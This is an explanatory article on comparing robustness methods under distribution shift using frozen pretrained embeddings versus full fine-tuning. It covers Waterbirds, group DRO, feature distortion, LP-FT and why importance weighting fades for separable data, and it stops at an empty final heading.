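# Frozen embeddings and full fine-tuning as two bases for comparing robustness methods under distribution shift

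## The two training setups and why researchers run both

A classifier learns from labeled examples to assign each input, such as a photograph or a comment, to one of a fixed set of classes. Its accuracy usually drops under distribution shift, which is a difference between the data used to train it and the data it receives in testing or use. A robustness method is a training procedure meant to keep accuracy high despite the shift.

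Image and text classifiers commonly start from a network pretrained on a large, general dataset. Researchers can freeze that network and train only a small classifier on its outputs, or they can fine-tune the whole network on the new task. A robustness method may raise accuracy in one setup but not the other, so some researchers run both.

### A task with misleading backgrounds

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built Waterbirds, a test case that the field still uses. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as seabirds and ducks, from landbirds. The researchers cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background to control where it appeared. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each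 kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

The image background in Waterbirds is spuriously correlated with the label, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. Suppose a classifier ignored the bird and answered "waterbird" whenever it detected water. Its in-distribution (ID) accuracy, measured on new images composed like the training set, would be 95%. Its out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, measured on the balanced test set, would be 50%. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy over predefined groups of examples, which in Waterbirds are the four combinations of bird and background. This classifier's worst-group accuracy would be zero because it would get every waterbird on land wrong.

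Worst-group accuracy is also a lower bound on overall accuracy when only the group proportions change, because overall accuracy is a weighted average of the group accuracies.

Real classifiers do better than this caricature, but by less than their average accuracy suggests. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network with empirical risk minimization (ERM), the usual baseline for robustness methods, and it reached 97.3% ID accuracy but 60.0% on its worst group. ERM is ordinary training. It minimizes the average loss, and the loss on an example grows as the model gives less probability to the correct class. A well-known alternative, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), minimizes the loss of the worst-performing group. The 56 waterbirds on land carry about 1% of the weight under ERM, whereas their weight under group DRO depends on how badly the model does on them.

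### What each setup trains

Both setups use a model of the same form, which Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, write in essentially this way:

f(x) = v · g(x)

Here g is the encoder, the pretrained network that turns an input x into a vector of numbers, and g(x) is the embedding of x. A ResNet-50, an image network that many of these studies use, produces 2,048 numbers per image. The linear head v has one weight for each of those numbers, and the dot product is the weighted sum that gives the class score. One sum is enough for two classes, but with more, each class has its own set of weights. The encoder as it came out of pretraining is written g₀.

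In the frozen setup, or linear probing, the researcher keeps g = g₀ and chooses v to minimize the loss on the task's training data, so each image's embedding stays the same throughout training. In the fine-tuning setup, training starts from g₀ and usually a head with random weights. Gradient descent then adjusts v and all the weights in g together, in many small steps that lower the loss. The embeddings change while the head is still adapting to them, which Kumar and colleagues showed can distort good pretrained features.

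Training a head on frozen embeddings is also easier mathematically. With the usual logistic loss and a small penalty on large weights, there is one best head, and a good solver finds it from any starting point. Fine-tuning can end at many different solutions, and the one a run reaches depends partly on its random seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the head's starting weights and the order of the data.

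ERM and group DRO can run in either setup. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) introduced in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, combines the two setups. It trains the whole network with ERM, then replaces the head with one fitted to group-balanced data. In the version they tested most, that data comes from a held-out validation set.

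### Measuring a method's effect

Let R be a model's score under shift, for instance its worst-group accuracy. Within one setup, the robustness effect of a method is

E = R(method) − R(baseline)

and the difference between setups is

D = E(fine-tuned) − E(frozen).

Computing D requires four scores. All the numbers in the following table are invented. The scores are worst-group accuracies in percent, and the baseline is ERM.

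| Imaginary method | Frozen: ERM | Frozen: method | Fine-tuned: ERM | Fine-tuned: method | E (frozen) | E (fine-tuned) | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps in both setups | 62 | 74 | 70 | 80 | +12 | +10 | −2 |
| Helps only when frozen | 62 | 74 | 70 | 70 | +12 | 0 | −12 |
| Helps only when fine-tuned | 62 | 62 | 70 | 80 | 0 | +10 | +10 |
| Opposite directions | 62 | 68 | 70 | 64 | +6 | −6 | −12 |

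D is −12 in two of the rows, but under fine-tuning the method does no harm in one and lowers the score by six points in the other, so D means little without the two effects behind it. It would also be a mistake to credit a method with a four-point gain because it scores 74 on frozen embeddings and fine-tuned ERM scores 70, since the two results differ in both method and setup.

A method can also raise R by making the model better overall. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, guard against this with a measure from earlier work, effective robustness. Across many models, OOD accuracy often rises linearly with ID accuracy once both are rescaled. Effective robustness is how far a model's OOD accuracy exceeds what a line fitted to reference models predicts from its ID accuracy. If the line predicts 60% and the model scores 63%,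 its effective robustness is 3 points. The correction can matter a good deal. On a test set that closely resembles the photo collection ImageNet, none of the 55 pretrained and fine-tuned models they measured, some of them very large, had an effective robustness above 1.80 points.

### Why researchers freeze the encoder

The obvious reason to use frozen embeddings is that they save compute. Once the embeddings are on disk, trying another method only requires fitting another linear head. Kirichenko and colleagues could run DFR on 1.2 million images in minutes on a single GPU after computing the embeddings once. They point out that group DRO, by contrast, requires several complete training runs just to choose its settings. The saving lets a study compare more methods and encoders. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) examines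 how reliable a classifier's uncertainty estimates are for its worst group. Its frozen-embedding study fitted heads with five methods on four encoders and two datasets, with five seeds each, for a total of 200 runs. With the embeddings already extracted, evaluating those runs took a few hours on one machine. The paper's fine-tuning study covered one encoder and three training objectives in 24 runs.

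All five methods in the frozen part of that study used the same saved embeddings, so a difference in performance between two of them cannot come from one having a better encoder.

The most interesting reason concerns what a frozen experiment isolates. Chan, D'Ascenzo and Cultrera di Montesano (2026), in *When Labels Have Structure*, designed a loss for classes that form a tree, so that confusing a husky with a beagle counts for less than confusing it with a motorcycle. They tested it on frozen embeddings from DINOv2-Large, an encoder that learned from images without labels. A linear head cannot build complex new features out of fixed ones, they argue, so the experiment measures the loss function separately from any interaction with feature learning. (Their other experiments trained networks from random starting weights, which is not fine-tuning. The two sets of results therefore do not yield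 a D.)

Some working systems also train only a classifier on frozen embeddings, so the frozen results are the relevant ones for them. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) fits logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, to embeddings of online comments, and describes this as ordinary practice where computing power is limited.

### Why they fine-tune as well

Kumar and colleagues call fine-tuning the more common way to use a pretrained encoder, and it usually gives better ID accuracy. Cohen-Wang and colleagues focus on full fine-tuning for the same reason. A finding about linear heads would not show what happens in fully fine-tuned models. Octadion and colleagues ran a fine-tuning study to test whether their result with frozen embeddings was an artifact of freezing.

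Many robustness methods also work by changing the features, which a fixed encoder does not allow. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes a method that first trains the encoder to produce features that do not vary with the background. It then fine-tunes with group DRO, using different learning rates for different layers to preserve what the first stage learned. Other methods constrain the encoder during fine-tuning. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) compares several of these, including one that penalizes an image encoder for losing information about an image's context. If the encoder is frozen, that penalty is constant and does not affect the choice of v, so the method reduces to ordinary training and E is exactly zero. This zero follows from the definition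 of the frozen setup and provides no information about the method.

Researchers sometimes compromise between the two setups. *FairSplit* (2026) presents a fairness method that divides up the embedding space, which requires something trainable to act on. For its tests on frozen encoders, the researchers added a small trainable network after the encoder. The encoder stays fixed, but the vector that reaches the head can change during training.

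### Two kinds of frozen features

Frozen embeddings can come from a general pretrained encoder that has never trained on the task, or from a network trained on the task, usually with ERM, and then frozen. Octadion and colleagues use both kinds in one study. Three of their frozen encoders are general ones, but their frozen ResNet-50 had already trained for ten epochs (passes through the data) on Waterbirds. Standard DFR also uses task-trained features.

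In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) fitted a DFR head to networks before and after fine-tuning on Waterbirds. Fine-tuning raised worst-group accuracy from 88.2% to 92.9% with a ResNet-50, but only from 94% to 94.3% with a larger encoder, ConvNeXt Large. The larger encoder's pretraining data includes many of the Waterbirds species as classes, so there was little left to learn. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main test of how well a method learns features. In their other image tasks, which involve celebrity portraits, satellite images and chest X-rays, training on the task improved the features of every model they tried.

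The choice of features changes what D measures. With a general frozen encoder, moving to fine-tuning both adapts the encoder to the task and lets the robustness method take part in adapting it. If the frozen features come from a network that ERM has already adapted, only the method's part in the adaptation is new, so the two ERM baselines should be nearly equal. Octadion and colleagues found this, with ERM reaching 51.0% worst-group accuracy on the frozen ResNet-50 and 51.6% in the Waterbirds fine-tuning study. Readers can't interpret the difference between frozen and fine-tuned results unless a study says which kind of frozen features it used.

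### What agreement and disagreement suggest

If a method helps by similar amounts in both setups, the simplest explanation is that its benefit comes from better weights in the head and does not depend on changing the encoder. Similar gains do not prove this, because a fine-tuned network could reach the same gain through different features. A more direct check is to refit the head of each fine-tuned model on the same balanced data and see whether the performance gap between them remains. Izmailov and colleagues used this check to trace most of group DRO's advantage to the last layer.

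If a method helps only under fine-tuning, this suggests that it works by changing the features, or that the frozen embeddings lack something any head would need. If it helps only on frozen embeddings, there are at least two plausible causes. Fine-tuning with ERM may already supply whatever the method adds, or a network with millions of adjustable weights may satisfy the method's objective on the training images without behaving much differently on new ones. Opposite effects in the two setups would be more surprising, and would suggest that an objective suited to weighting existing features does harm when it also shapes them.

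These readings all assume that the two setups differ only in whether the encoder trains. Often they differ in other ways, and each of the following could produce a nonzero D, or hide one:

- The encoder or the dataset may have changed along with the setup. The fine-tuning experiment in *FairSplit* predicts age on one collection of faces, while its frozen experiments use different encoders and different labels on another collection. Each result can stand alone, but subtracting one from the other would mean nothing.
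- The baseline may be weaker in one setup because nobody tuned it properly. With ERM on Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues measured 60.0% worst-group accuracy under standard settings and 21.3% under a much stronger penalty on large weights. That swing of almost 39 points would go straight into E.
- The method may use data that the baseline lacks. DFR usually fits its head on held-out images with group labels, and Kirichenko and colleagues found this significantly better than reusing training images. Some of its advantage over plain ERM may therefore belong to the data.
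- Scores near 100% leave little room for improvement. On frozen embeddings, the loss of Chan and colleagues gained 0.28 points over standard training on CIFAR-100, a set of small everyday images, and 5.06 points on a set of aircraft photographs. The baselines were 96.62% and 53.91%. As a share of the baseline's errors the two gains are about 8% and 11%, which is much closer than the raw points suggest.
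- The difference may be chance. D combines the random error of four scores, and in Waterbirds the group that usually decides the result has only 56 training images.

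## Linear probing against fine-tuning on ten distribution shifts

Plain ERM, with no robustness method added, scores differently under shift in the two setups. Kumar and colleagues measured this difference on ten distribution shifts. Fine-tuning averaged higher ID accuracy than a linear head on frozen embeddings (85.1% against 82.9%) but lower OOD accuracy (59.3% against 66.2%). The result was surprising because earlier researchers had usually fine-tuned the whole network even when they cared about OOD accuracy. Much later work builds on it.

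### The experiment

The ten shifts use six training sets:

- CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes. One shifted test set, STL, is a separate photo collection that shares nine of the classes. The other, CIFAR-10.1, is a set of new images gathered in almost the same way as the originals.
- Living-17 and Entity-30 regroup ImageNet photographs into broad categories and change the subtypes. In Living-17, for example, the training bears are black bears and sloth bears, and the OOD bears are brown bears and polar bears.
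- DomainNet has sketches for training, and clip art, paintings and photographs of the same objects for testing.
- FMoW has satellite images of North America for training, and of Africa and Europe for testing.
- ImageNet has four shifted test sets: a close replication (ImageNetV2), artistic renditions (ImageNet-R), sketches (ImageNet-Sketch), and photographs that an earlier network got wrong (ImageNet-A).

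The encoder varied with the task. MoCo-v2 was trained on unlabeled ImageNet photographs, MoCo-TP on unlabeled satellite images, and CLIP on 400 million images paired with text. All the encoders were ResNet-50 networks except the one used for the ImageNet task, which was a ViT-B/16 vision transformer.

| Shift | Encoder | Fine-tuned OOD (%) | Frozen OOD (%) | Frozen minus fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
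| CIFAR-10 to STL | MoCo-v2 | 82.4 | 85.1 | +2.7 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | MoCo-v2 | 92.3 | 82.7 | −9.6 |
| Entity-30 | MoCo-v2 | 60.7 | 63.2 | +2.5 |
| Living-17 | MoCo-v2 | 77.8 | 82.2 | +4.4 |
| DomainNet | CLIP | 55.5 | 79.7 | +24.2 |
| FMoW | MoCo-TP | 32.0 | 36.6 | +4.6 |
| ImageNetV2 | CLIP ViT | 71.5 | 69.7 | −1.8 |
| ImageNet-R | CLIP ViT | 52.4 | 70.6 | +18.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | CLIP ViT | 40.5 | 46.4 | +5.9 |
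| ImageNet-A | CLIP ViT | 27.8 | 45.7 | +17.9 |
| Average | | 59.3 | 66.2 | +6.9 |

For fine-tuning, the researchers tried six learning rates (the size of each gradient step) and used accuracy on held-out ID data to choose the best rate and when to stop training. For the frozen setup, they fitted logistic regression and chose the strength of its penalty on large weights in the same way. They ran every configuration three times with different seeds and averaged the results. ImageNet required too much compute for that, so there they tried three learning rates and ran each configuration once. They did not use OOD data for any of these choices.

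Linear probing outperformed full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. Fine-tuning did better only on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, the two test sets that closely replicate the training distribution.

The average gap of 6.9 points is not typical of the individual shifts, and the median is 4.5. DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A account for 60 of the 69 points that the ten differences add up to. The ten results are also not independent, since the four ImageNet rows come from the same pair of models.

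DomainNet was the only training set on which fine-tuning also did worse than linear probing on ID data, at 84.5% against 89.4%. Kumar and colleagues suspect that its roughly 20,000 training images were too few. Some of the 24-point gap therefore reflects a fine-tuned model that was worse in general. But small training sets can't explain the whole pattern, because ImageNet has over a million images and also shows large gaps.

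When the settings for both methods were chosen by OOD accuracy, which nobody could do in practice, the averages rose to 61.3% for fine-tuning and 67.1% for linear probing, and the better method changed only on FMoW. On ImageNet, fine-tuning used randomly cropped and flipped images, while linear probing did not. Fine-tuning did worse both ID and OOD without the cropping and flipping.

### How fine-tuning distorts features

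Kumar and colleagues attribute the gap to an effect they call feature distortion. Fine-tuning changes the encoder's features more for inputs that resemble the training data than for other inputs. The head then adapts to the changed features and fits the features of other inputs badly.

The effect is easiest to derive when the encoder is linear, so that g(x) = Bx for some matrix B and the model predicts v · Bx. Let the error on a training example be e = v · Bx − y, where y is the correct output, and let the loss be e². The gradient of the loss with respect to B is

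2e v xᵀ

so each step of gradient descent adds some multiple of v xᵀ to B. Now take a direction u at right angles to every training input. The step changes Bu by a multiple of v(x · u), and x · u is zero. However long training runs, the encoder's output for u stays exactly as pretraining left it, while its output for the training inputs moves.

A small example shows why this matters. Suppose each input is a pair of numbers and the correct output is their sum, so the true weights are (1, 1). The only training input is (1, 0), with correct output 1. The encoder turns each input into a single number using B = (0.707, 0.707), which points in the same direction as the true weights and only needs scaling. The head v is therefore also a single number, and it starts at 0.

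In the frozen setup, v must satisfy 0.707v = 1, so v = 1.414 and the model's overall weights are vB = (1, 1). The model has recovered the true function from one example because the pretrained encoder already contained the relation between the two inputs.

In the fine-tuning setup, v and the first entry of B both move, and the second entry stays at 0.707. With infinitely small steps, which mathematicians call gradient flow, they move at the rates

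dv/dt = 2(1 − vB₁)B₁  and  dB₁/dt = 2(1 − vB₁)v.

Multiply the first equation by v and the second by B₁, and the right-hand sides are identical. So v² and B₁² grow at the same rate, and their difference never changes. Since B₂ is constant, v² − |B|² is constant too. It starts at 0 − 1 = −1, which means that v² − B₁² stays at −0.5. Training ends when the model fits its example, at vB₁ = 1. Putting v = 1/B₁ into the previous relation gives

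B₁² − 1/B₁² = 0.5

and the solution is B₁ ≈ 1.13 and v ≈ 0.88. The encoder has become (1.13, 0.71), and the overall weights are (1, 0.62).

Both models fit the training input perfectly. On the new input (0, 1), where the correct answer is 1, the frozen model outputs 1 and the fine-tuned model outputs 0.62. The fine-tuned model's output on this input is 0.707v, where v is the head weight, because fine-tuning leaves that half of the encoder unchanged. A correct answer would require v to reach 1.414, but fine-tuning also increases the other half of the encoder, so the model fits the training input when v is only 0.88. Stopping early would not help, because v rises steadily from 0 to 0.88 and the output on (0, 1) therefore never exceeds 0.62 during training.

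The example depends on a good encoder. If B starts at (0.6, 0.8), about eight degrees off, the same calculation gives (1, 1.33) for the frozen setup and (1, 0.73) for fine-tuning, which is slightly closer to the truth. The encoder gave too much weight to the second input, fine-tuning gave it too little, and the two errors partly cancelled. If the encoder is off in the other direction, at (0.8, 0.6), the weight on the second input is 0.75 for the frozen setup and 0.51 for fine-tuning, so the frozen setup wins again. Kumar and colleagues say their general bound is looser than they would like because of this kind of cancellation, which they think is very unlikely in practice.

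Their theorem extends the argument to many dimensions. It covers two-layer linear networks that learn by gradient flow on squared error, and it needs several conditions:

- Some linear head on an ideal encoder gives the correct output for ID and OOD inputs alike, and the pretrained encoder is close to that ideal.
- The training inputs leave many directions of the input space unexplored, and the OOD inputs vary in those directions.
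- The head starts at zero or at random, and so is probably far from the right one.
- The directions that the encoder responds to lie neither wholly inside nor wholly outside the space that the training data cover.

Under these conditions, as the pretrained encoder approaches the ideal one, the frozen setup's OOD loss becomes negligible compared with fine-tuning's. As in the small example, this holds throughout fine-tuning. If the encoder is imperfect, fine-tuning reaches a lower error on ID data, because it can correct the encoder wherever it has training data.

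The theory covers two-layer linear networks, so Kumar and colleagues looked for distortion in real image networks by measuring how far each image's embedding moved during fine-tuning. On Living-17 the average distance was 0.0188 for ID images and 0.0167 for OOD images. The ID embeddings moved further, as predicted, but the OOD embeddings still moved 89% as far, whereas in the linear model they don't move at all in the unexplored directions. On FMoW the OOD embeddings moved further than the ID ones. These measurements are at best weak support for the theory's prediction about which features change.

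The linear model also cannot show when further feature learning is useful. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, point out that networks of this type favor the same solutions whether their features barely change or change a great deal in training. In a different simplified network, they found that starting pretraining with small weights in the earlier layers let fine-tuning both reuse and refine pretrained features, which improved accuracy on tasks that needed only some of those features. They studied new data from the same task rather than shifted data, but their result suggests that the harm from updating an encoder depends partly on its initialization.

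### Fitting the head first

Linear probing then fine-tuning (LP-FT) is one remedy if the problem starts with a bad head. It first trains a head on frozen embeddings, then fine-tunes the whole network starting from that head. In the two-number example, LP-FT would start from v = 1.414 and B = (0.707, 0.707). The training error is already zero there, so the gradient is zero and the weights stay at (1, 1).

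Practitioners had used this two-step procedure before, but not to improve OOD accuracy. Kumar and colleagues found that it averaged 85.7% ID and 68.9% OOD, both higher than either setup alone. On STL it reached 90.7%, against 85.1% for the frozen setup. It also did best, at 93.5%, on CIFAR-10.1, where plain fine-tuning had beaten the frozen setup. On Entity-30 it trailed the frozen setup by 62.3% to 63.2%, a difference within the confidence intervals. The procedure takes about as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning. On ImageNet, the researchers kept the compute comparable by giving each stage half the usual number of epochs.

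Better ID accuracy does not fully explain the OOD gain. When saved versions of two CIFAR-10 models, one from each procedure, both had 97.2% ID accuracy, the LP-FT model scored 90.2% on STL and the fine-tuned one 81.8%. LP-FT therefore had higher effective robustness, in the sense used in the previous section.

The embeddings also moved far less, by a factor of 17 to 19 on Living-17 and about 30 on CIFAR-10. This supports the theory better than the small difference between ID and OOD images does, because changing only the starting head had a large effect of the kind the theory predicts. Other ways of protecting the encoder also helped. On Living-17, plain fine-tuning scored 77.8% OOD. Giving the head a learning rate ten times the encoder's raised the score to 80.4%, and penalizing movement of the encoder away from its pretrained weights raised it to 80.0%. Side-tuning, which freezes the encoder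 and trains a second network beside it, reached 81.0%, with some loss of ID accuracy. LP-FT reached 82.6%.

*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) also found that LP-FT changed language models' features less than plain fine-tuning did and gave better OOD accuracy.

On some tasks, LP-FT is close to the frozen setup with a small correction. Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023), in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, repeated the comparison on three of the training sets and measured how similar each encoder was to its original state after training, on a scale where 1 means no change. After LP-FT the similarity was 0.99 on Living-17 and 0.92 on DomainNet. To get acceptable results on those two tasks, they had to use very small learning rates, between 0.0000003 and 0.00001, and freeze some of the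 network's normalization settings. LP-FT was about a point better OOD than the frozen setup on Living-17 and no better on DomainNet.

LP-FT (linear probing followed by fine-tuning) does not help on every dataset. In *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023) applied it to a vision transformer pretrained on unlabeled ImageNet images. With the full training set, it raised OOD accuracy by 7.5 points over their reference model on Camelyon, a set of tissue scans from different hospitals. On iWildCam, a set of animal photographs from different camera traps, it lowered OOD accuracy by 0.2 points and effective robustness by 1.4. With a CLIP encoder on iWildCam, LP-FT scored 6.1 points below the same reference model.

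The most direct challenge to the explanation comes from Boursier and Flammarion (2026), who argue in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* that LP-FT "only delays feature distortion". They consider a task that needs one feature the pretrained encoder lacks. The linear head cannot supply that feature, so the best available head compensates by giving the existing features the wrong weights. During fine-tuning, the network has to learn the missing feature and undo the compensation, and the existing features change in the process. This result is compatible with the proof by Kumar and colleagues that LP-FT avoids distortion, because their proof assumes perfect pretrained features, which leave no error to correct after the first stage.

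Boursier and Flammarion tested the argument on a small simulated network with 20 pretrained features and one missing feature. They measured distortion by refitting the head on the original pretraining task and recording the remaining error. LP-FT had about as much distortion as full fine-tuning, and its test error was low in the first epochs but then rose. The frozen setup kept its features intact but could not learn the missing one, so its error levelled off. Training the head much faster than the encoder and penalizing movement away from the pretrained weights both worked well, but took many more epochs.

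That simulation used test data from the same distribution as the training data, so it shows that LP-FT can distort features, but not how much this would lower OOD accuracy. Since the damage appears late in training and on ID data, early stopping based on ID validation accuracy, which Kumar and colleagues used, might avoid much of it.

### When the frozen setup loses its advantage

The theory requires good pretrained features and a large shift. Kumar and colleagues tested the first condition by changing the encoder on the same task, Living-17. Their copy of MoCo-v1, an older version of MoCo-v2, was 10% less accurate on ImageNet.

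| Encoder on Living-17 | Frozen OOD (%) | Fine-tuned OOD (%) | Frozen minus fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v1 | 66 | 71 | −5 |
| MoCo-v2 | 82.2 | 77.8 | +4.4 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 78.6 | 67.3 | +11.3 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 87.6 | 81.5 | +6.1 |

Fine-tuning outperforms the frozen setup with the weakest encoder. Kumar and colleagues expect the frozen setup's advantage to grow as pretraining improves, but the table does not show a steady trend. The advantage is smaller with the encoder that has the best OOD scores than with the CLIP ResNet-50, although the two also differ in architecture. LP-FT scored about 1.5 points lower than the frozen setup with both CLIP encoders.

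The original study's evidence for the second condition is the pair of close replications, where fine-tuning did win. But the boundary between a small shift and a large one is hard to locate. Trivedi and colleagues used the same kind of encoder on CIFAR-10 and found fine-tuning ahead on both shifted test sets, by 7.7 and 3.5 points. One of those sets was STL, where Kumar and colleagues had found the frozen setup ahead by 2.7 points. The larger gaps did replicate, with the frozen setup winning by 35 points on DomainNet and by almost 10 on Living-17. A lead of two or three points in one study may therefore depend on details of the training procedure, while the direction of the result on DomainNet and Living-17 looks solid.

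Pretrained features must also suit the shifted data. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) trained linear heads on frozen CLIP embeddings of handwritten digits, then tested them on digits with increasing amounts of random pixel noise. On clean digits, the heads did as well as networks trained from scratch. At the mildest of ten noise levels, the CLIP ResNet-50 had already lost more than 40 points relative to the network trained from scratch. Li and colleagues suggest this is because such noise is very rare in CLIP's pretraining data. The results on rotated digits fit this explanation. The pretrained encoders were only slightly worse than networks trained from scratch under mild and moderate rotation, and much better under strong rotation.

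That experiment shows that a frozen encoder can perform excellently on ID data and still fail on a shift that a person would barely notice. It did not include fine-tuning the same encoders, so we cannot conclude that fine-tuning would have coped with the noise. The head must also be responsible for some of the failure, since refitting it with mildly noisy digits in its training data could improve accuracy a good deal without changing the encoder.

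For some shifts, the quality of pretraining hardly matters. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish shifts that introduce something new, such as night photographs when all the training photographs show daytime, from shifts that only change how often familiar combinations occur. They built two of each kind from ImageNet and fine-tuned pretrained vision transformers on them, using both ordinary fine-tuning and LP-FT. Pretraining gave substantial effective robustness when the test images had an unfamiliar tint or were upside down, but almost none when the tint was spuriously correlated with the label in the training data or when only the class frequencies changed.

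They also proved a result for logistic regression that resembles the gradient argument above. After training, the model's weights are the sum of two parts. One is determined by the training data alone, and the other is the component of the starting weights in directions orthogonal to all the training inputs. Pretraining can only affect the second part, so it can only help on inputs that have a component in those directions.

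The Waterbirds training set includes even waterbirds on land, so the balanced test set contains no new kind of image. The theorem's condition that OOD inputs vary in unexplored directions therefore does not clearly hold for Waterbirds or the many benchmarks like it, and the theorem gives no reason to expect frozen embeddings to do better than full fine-tuning. If a robustness method does better in one setup than the other on a spurious correlation, the way it weights the training examples is a more likely explanation than feature distortion.

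### The setup changes the baseline

The choice between frozen embeddings and fine-tuning also determines the baseline for comparing robustness methods. With the same encoder, training images and ERM objective, switching from frozen embeddings to fine-tuning changed OOD accuracy by between -24.2 and +9.6 points. Many of the improvements claimed for robustness methods are smaller than that.

The fine-tuned baseline can also vary with the training recipe. *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD* (2022) compares two standard optimizers, plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight. Across seven pretrained models and five distribution-shift benchmarks, AdamW was largely better, often by substantial margins on newer architectures such as vision transformers. The differences were generally smaller on ResNets. A method tested against an SGD baseline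 could therefore appear to add robustness that a different optimizer would have provided.

In the Living-17 experiments, penalizing movement of the encoder raised OOD accuracy under fine-tuning from 77.8% to 80.0%, so E(fine-tuned) is about +2. E(frozen) is 0, as it is for any penalty on the encoder, so D is also about +2. A paper with only fine-tuning experiments could correctly report that the penalty improves robustness by two points. Its readers would not learn that plain ERM on the frozen embeddings scores 82.2%, which is twice as large an improvement over fine-tuning without the penalty.

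## Why reweighting can change a linear classifier and leave a large network unchanged

Many robustness methods keep the model as it is and change how much each training example counts. The simplest is importance weighting, which multiplies the loss on example i by a weight wᵢ. Training then minimizes

(1/n) Σ wᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where n is the number of examples and ℓ is the loss on one of them. A common choice makes each weight inversely proportional to the size of the example's group. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land then carry a quarter of the total weight instead of about 1%. Group DRO also reweights groups, but its weights change during training.

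Example weights matter when a model can't avoid making errors on the training set, because they determine how much each error adds to the loss. A large network can often fit every training example, and then there may be no errors to trade off against each other.

### One embedding, 100 examples

Suppose that 90 positive and 10 negative training examples all have the same embedding. In the frozen setup, the head has to give all 100 the same score s. Logistic regression treats s as the log-odds, the logarithm of the positive class's probability divided by the negative class's. If each negative example has weight w and each positive example has weight 1, the total loss is

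90 ln(1 + e⁻ˢ) + 10w ln(1 + eˢ)

and setting its derivative to zero gives

s = ln(9/w).

Without weighting, s is ln 9, or about 2.2, which corresponds to a 90% probability of the positive class. Giving the negatives a weight of w = 9 makes s = 0, or 50%. With w = 20, s is about −0.8, so the prediction changes to negative. More training would not change these scores.

Now suppose that fine-tuning picks up a detail that distinguishes the two kinds of example, and moves the one-dimensional embedding x to +1 for positives and −1 for negatives. The head's score is now ax + b, and with a = 10 and b = 0 the loss on each example is about 0.00005. The total is about 0.005 without weights and 0.008 when each negative has a weight of nine. With any positive weights, a larger a brings the total closer to zero, so no choice of weights forces the model to accept a higher loss on one class to lower the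 loss on the other.

### Why the weights drop out

Many classifiers can fit the same training data, so fitting it under different example weights doesn't guarantee the same classifier. For linear classifiers, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved which one gradient descent approaches. Their theorem assumes a logistic or similar loss with no regularization, and linearly separable data, meaning that some linear classifier gets every training example right. The head's weights then grow without bound, but their direction, which alone determines the predicted class, converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

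The argument uses each example's margin m, which is its score, with the sign flipped for negative examples. When m is large, the logistic loss is very close to e⁻ᵐ, and so is the example's pull on the gradient. An example with a margin of 10 pulls about 148 times as hard as one with a margin of 15. As all the margins grow, the examples nearest the boundary come to dominate completely. An importance weight changes the pull to

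w e⁻ᵐ = e^−(m − ln w)

so weighting an example nine times is equivalent to subtracting ln 9, or 2.2, from its margin. In the frozen example, a shift of 2.2 was enough to erase the model's preference for the positive class. Here the margins grow without limit, and a fixed shift matters less and less.

With the two embeddings at +1 and −1, the whole course of training has an exact solution. Take e⁻ᵐ as the loss, start from a = b = 0, and let the steps be infinitely small. After training time t,

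a + b = ln(1 + 180t)  and  a − b = ln(1 + 20wt).

The boundary is at x = −b/a. If w = 9, the two right-hand sides are equal, so b is zero and the boundary is always at 0, halfway between the classes. Without weighting it starts out too close to the negatives:

| Training time t | Boundary, unweighted | Boundary, negatives weighted nine times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.70 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.26 | 0 |
| 100 | −0.13 | 0 |
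| 10,000 | −0.08 | 0 |

At t = 1, the unweighted classifier misclassifies a new negative example with an embedding of −0.2, while the weighted one classifies it correctly. By t = 100 both classify it correctly, so weighting no longer improves robustness on this example. Training accuracy would not have revealed this change, because all 100 training examples were on the correct side of the boundary from the start.

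Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved the general version. On separable data, a linear classifier approaches the same maximum-margin direction under any bounded positive weights. The remaining error shrinks extremely slowly, in proportion to 1/log t, and the weights affect only the constant factor. Training is faster if the larger weights fall on examples near the boundary. On data that no linear classifier can separate, the weights do determine the solution, as in the 90/10 example.

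They prove a weaker result for neural networks, which is that as regularization shrinks to zero, the best solution reaches the same normalized margin however the examples are weighted. Two networks could have equal margins and still classify new images differently. The optimizer can matter too, since Soudry and colleagues note that adaptive methods such as Adam change the direction that training approaches.

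### How quickly the effect fades

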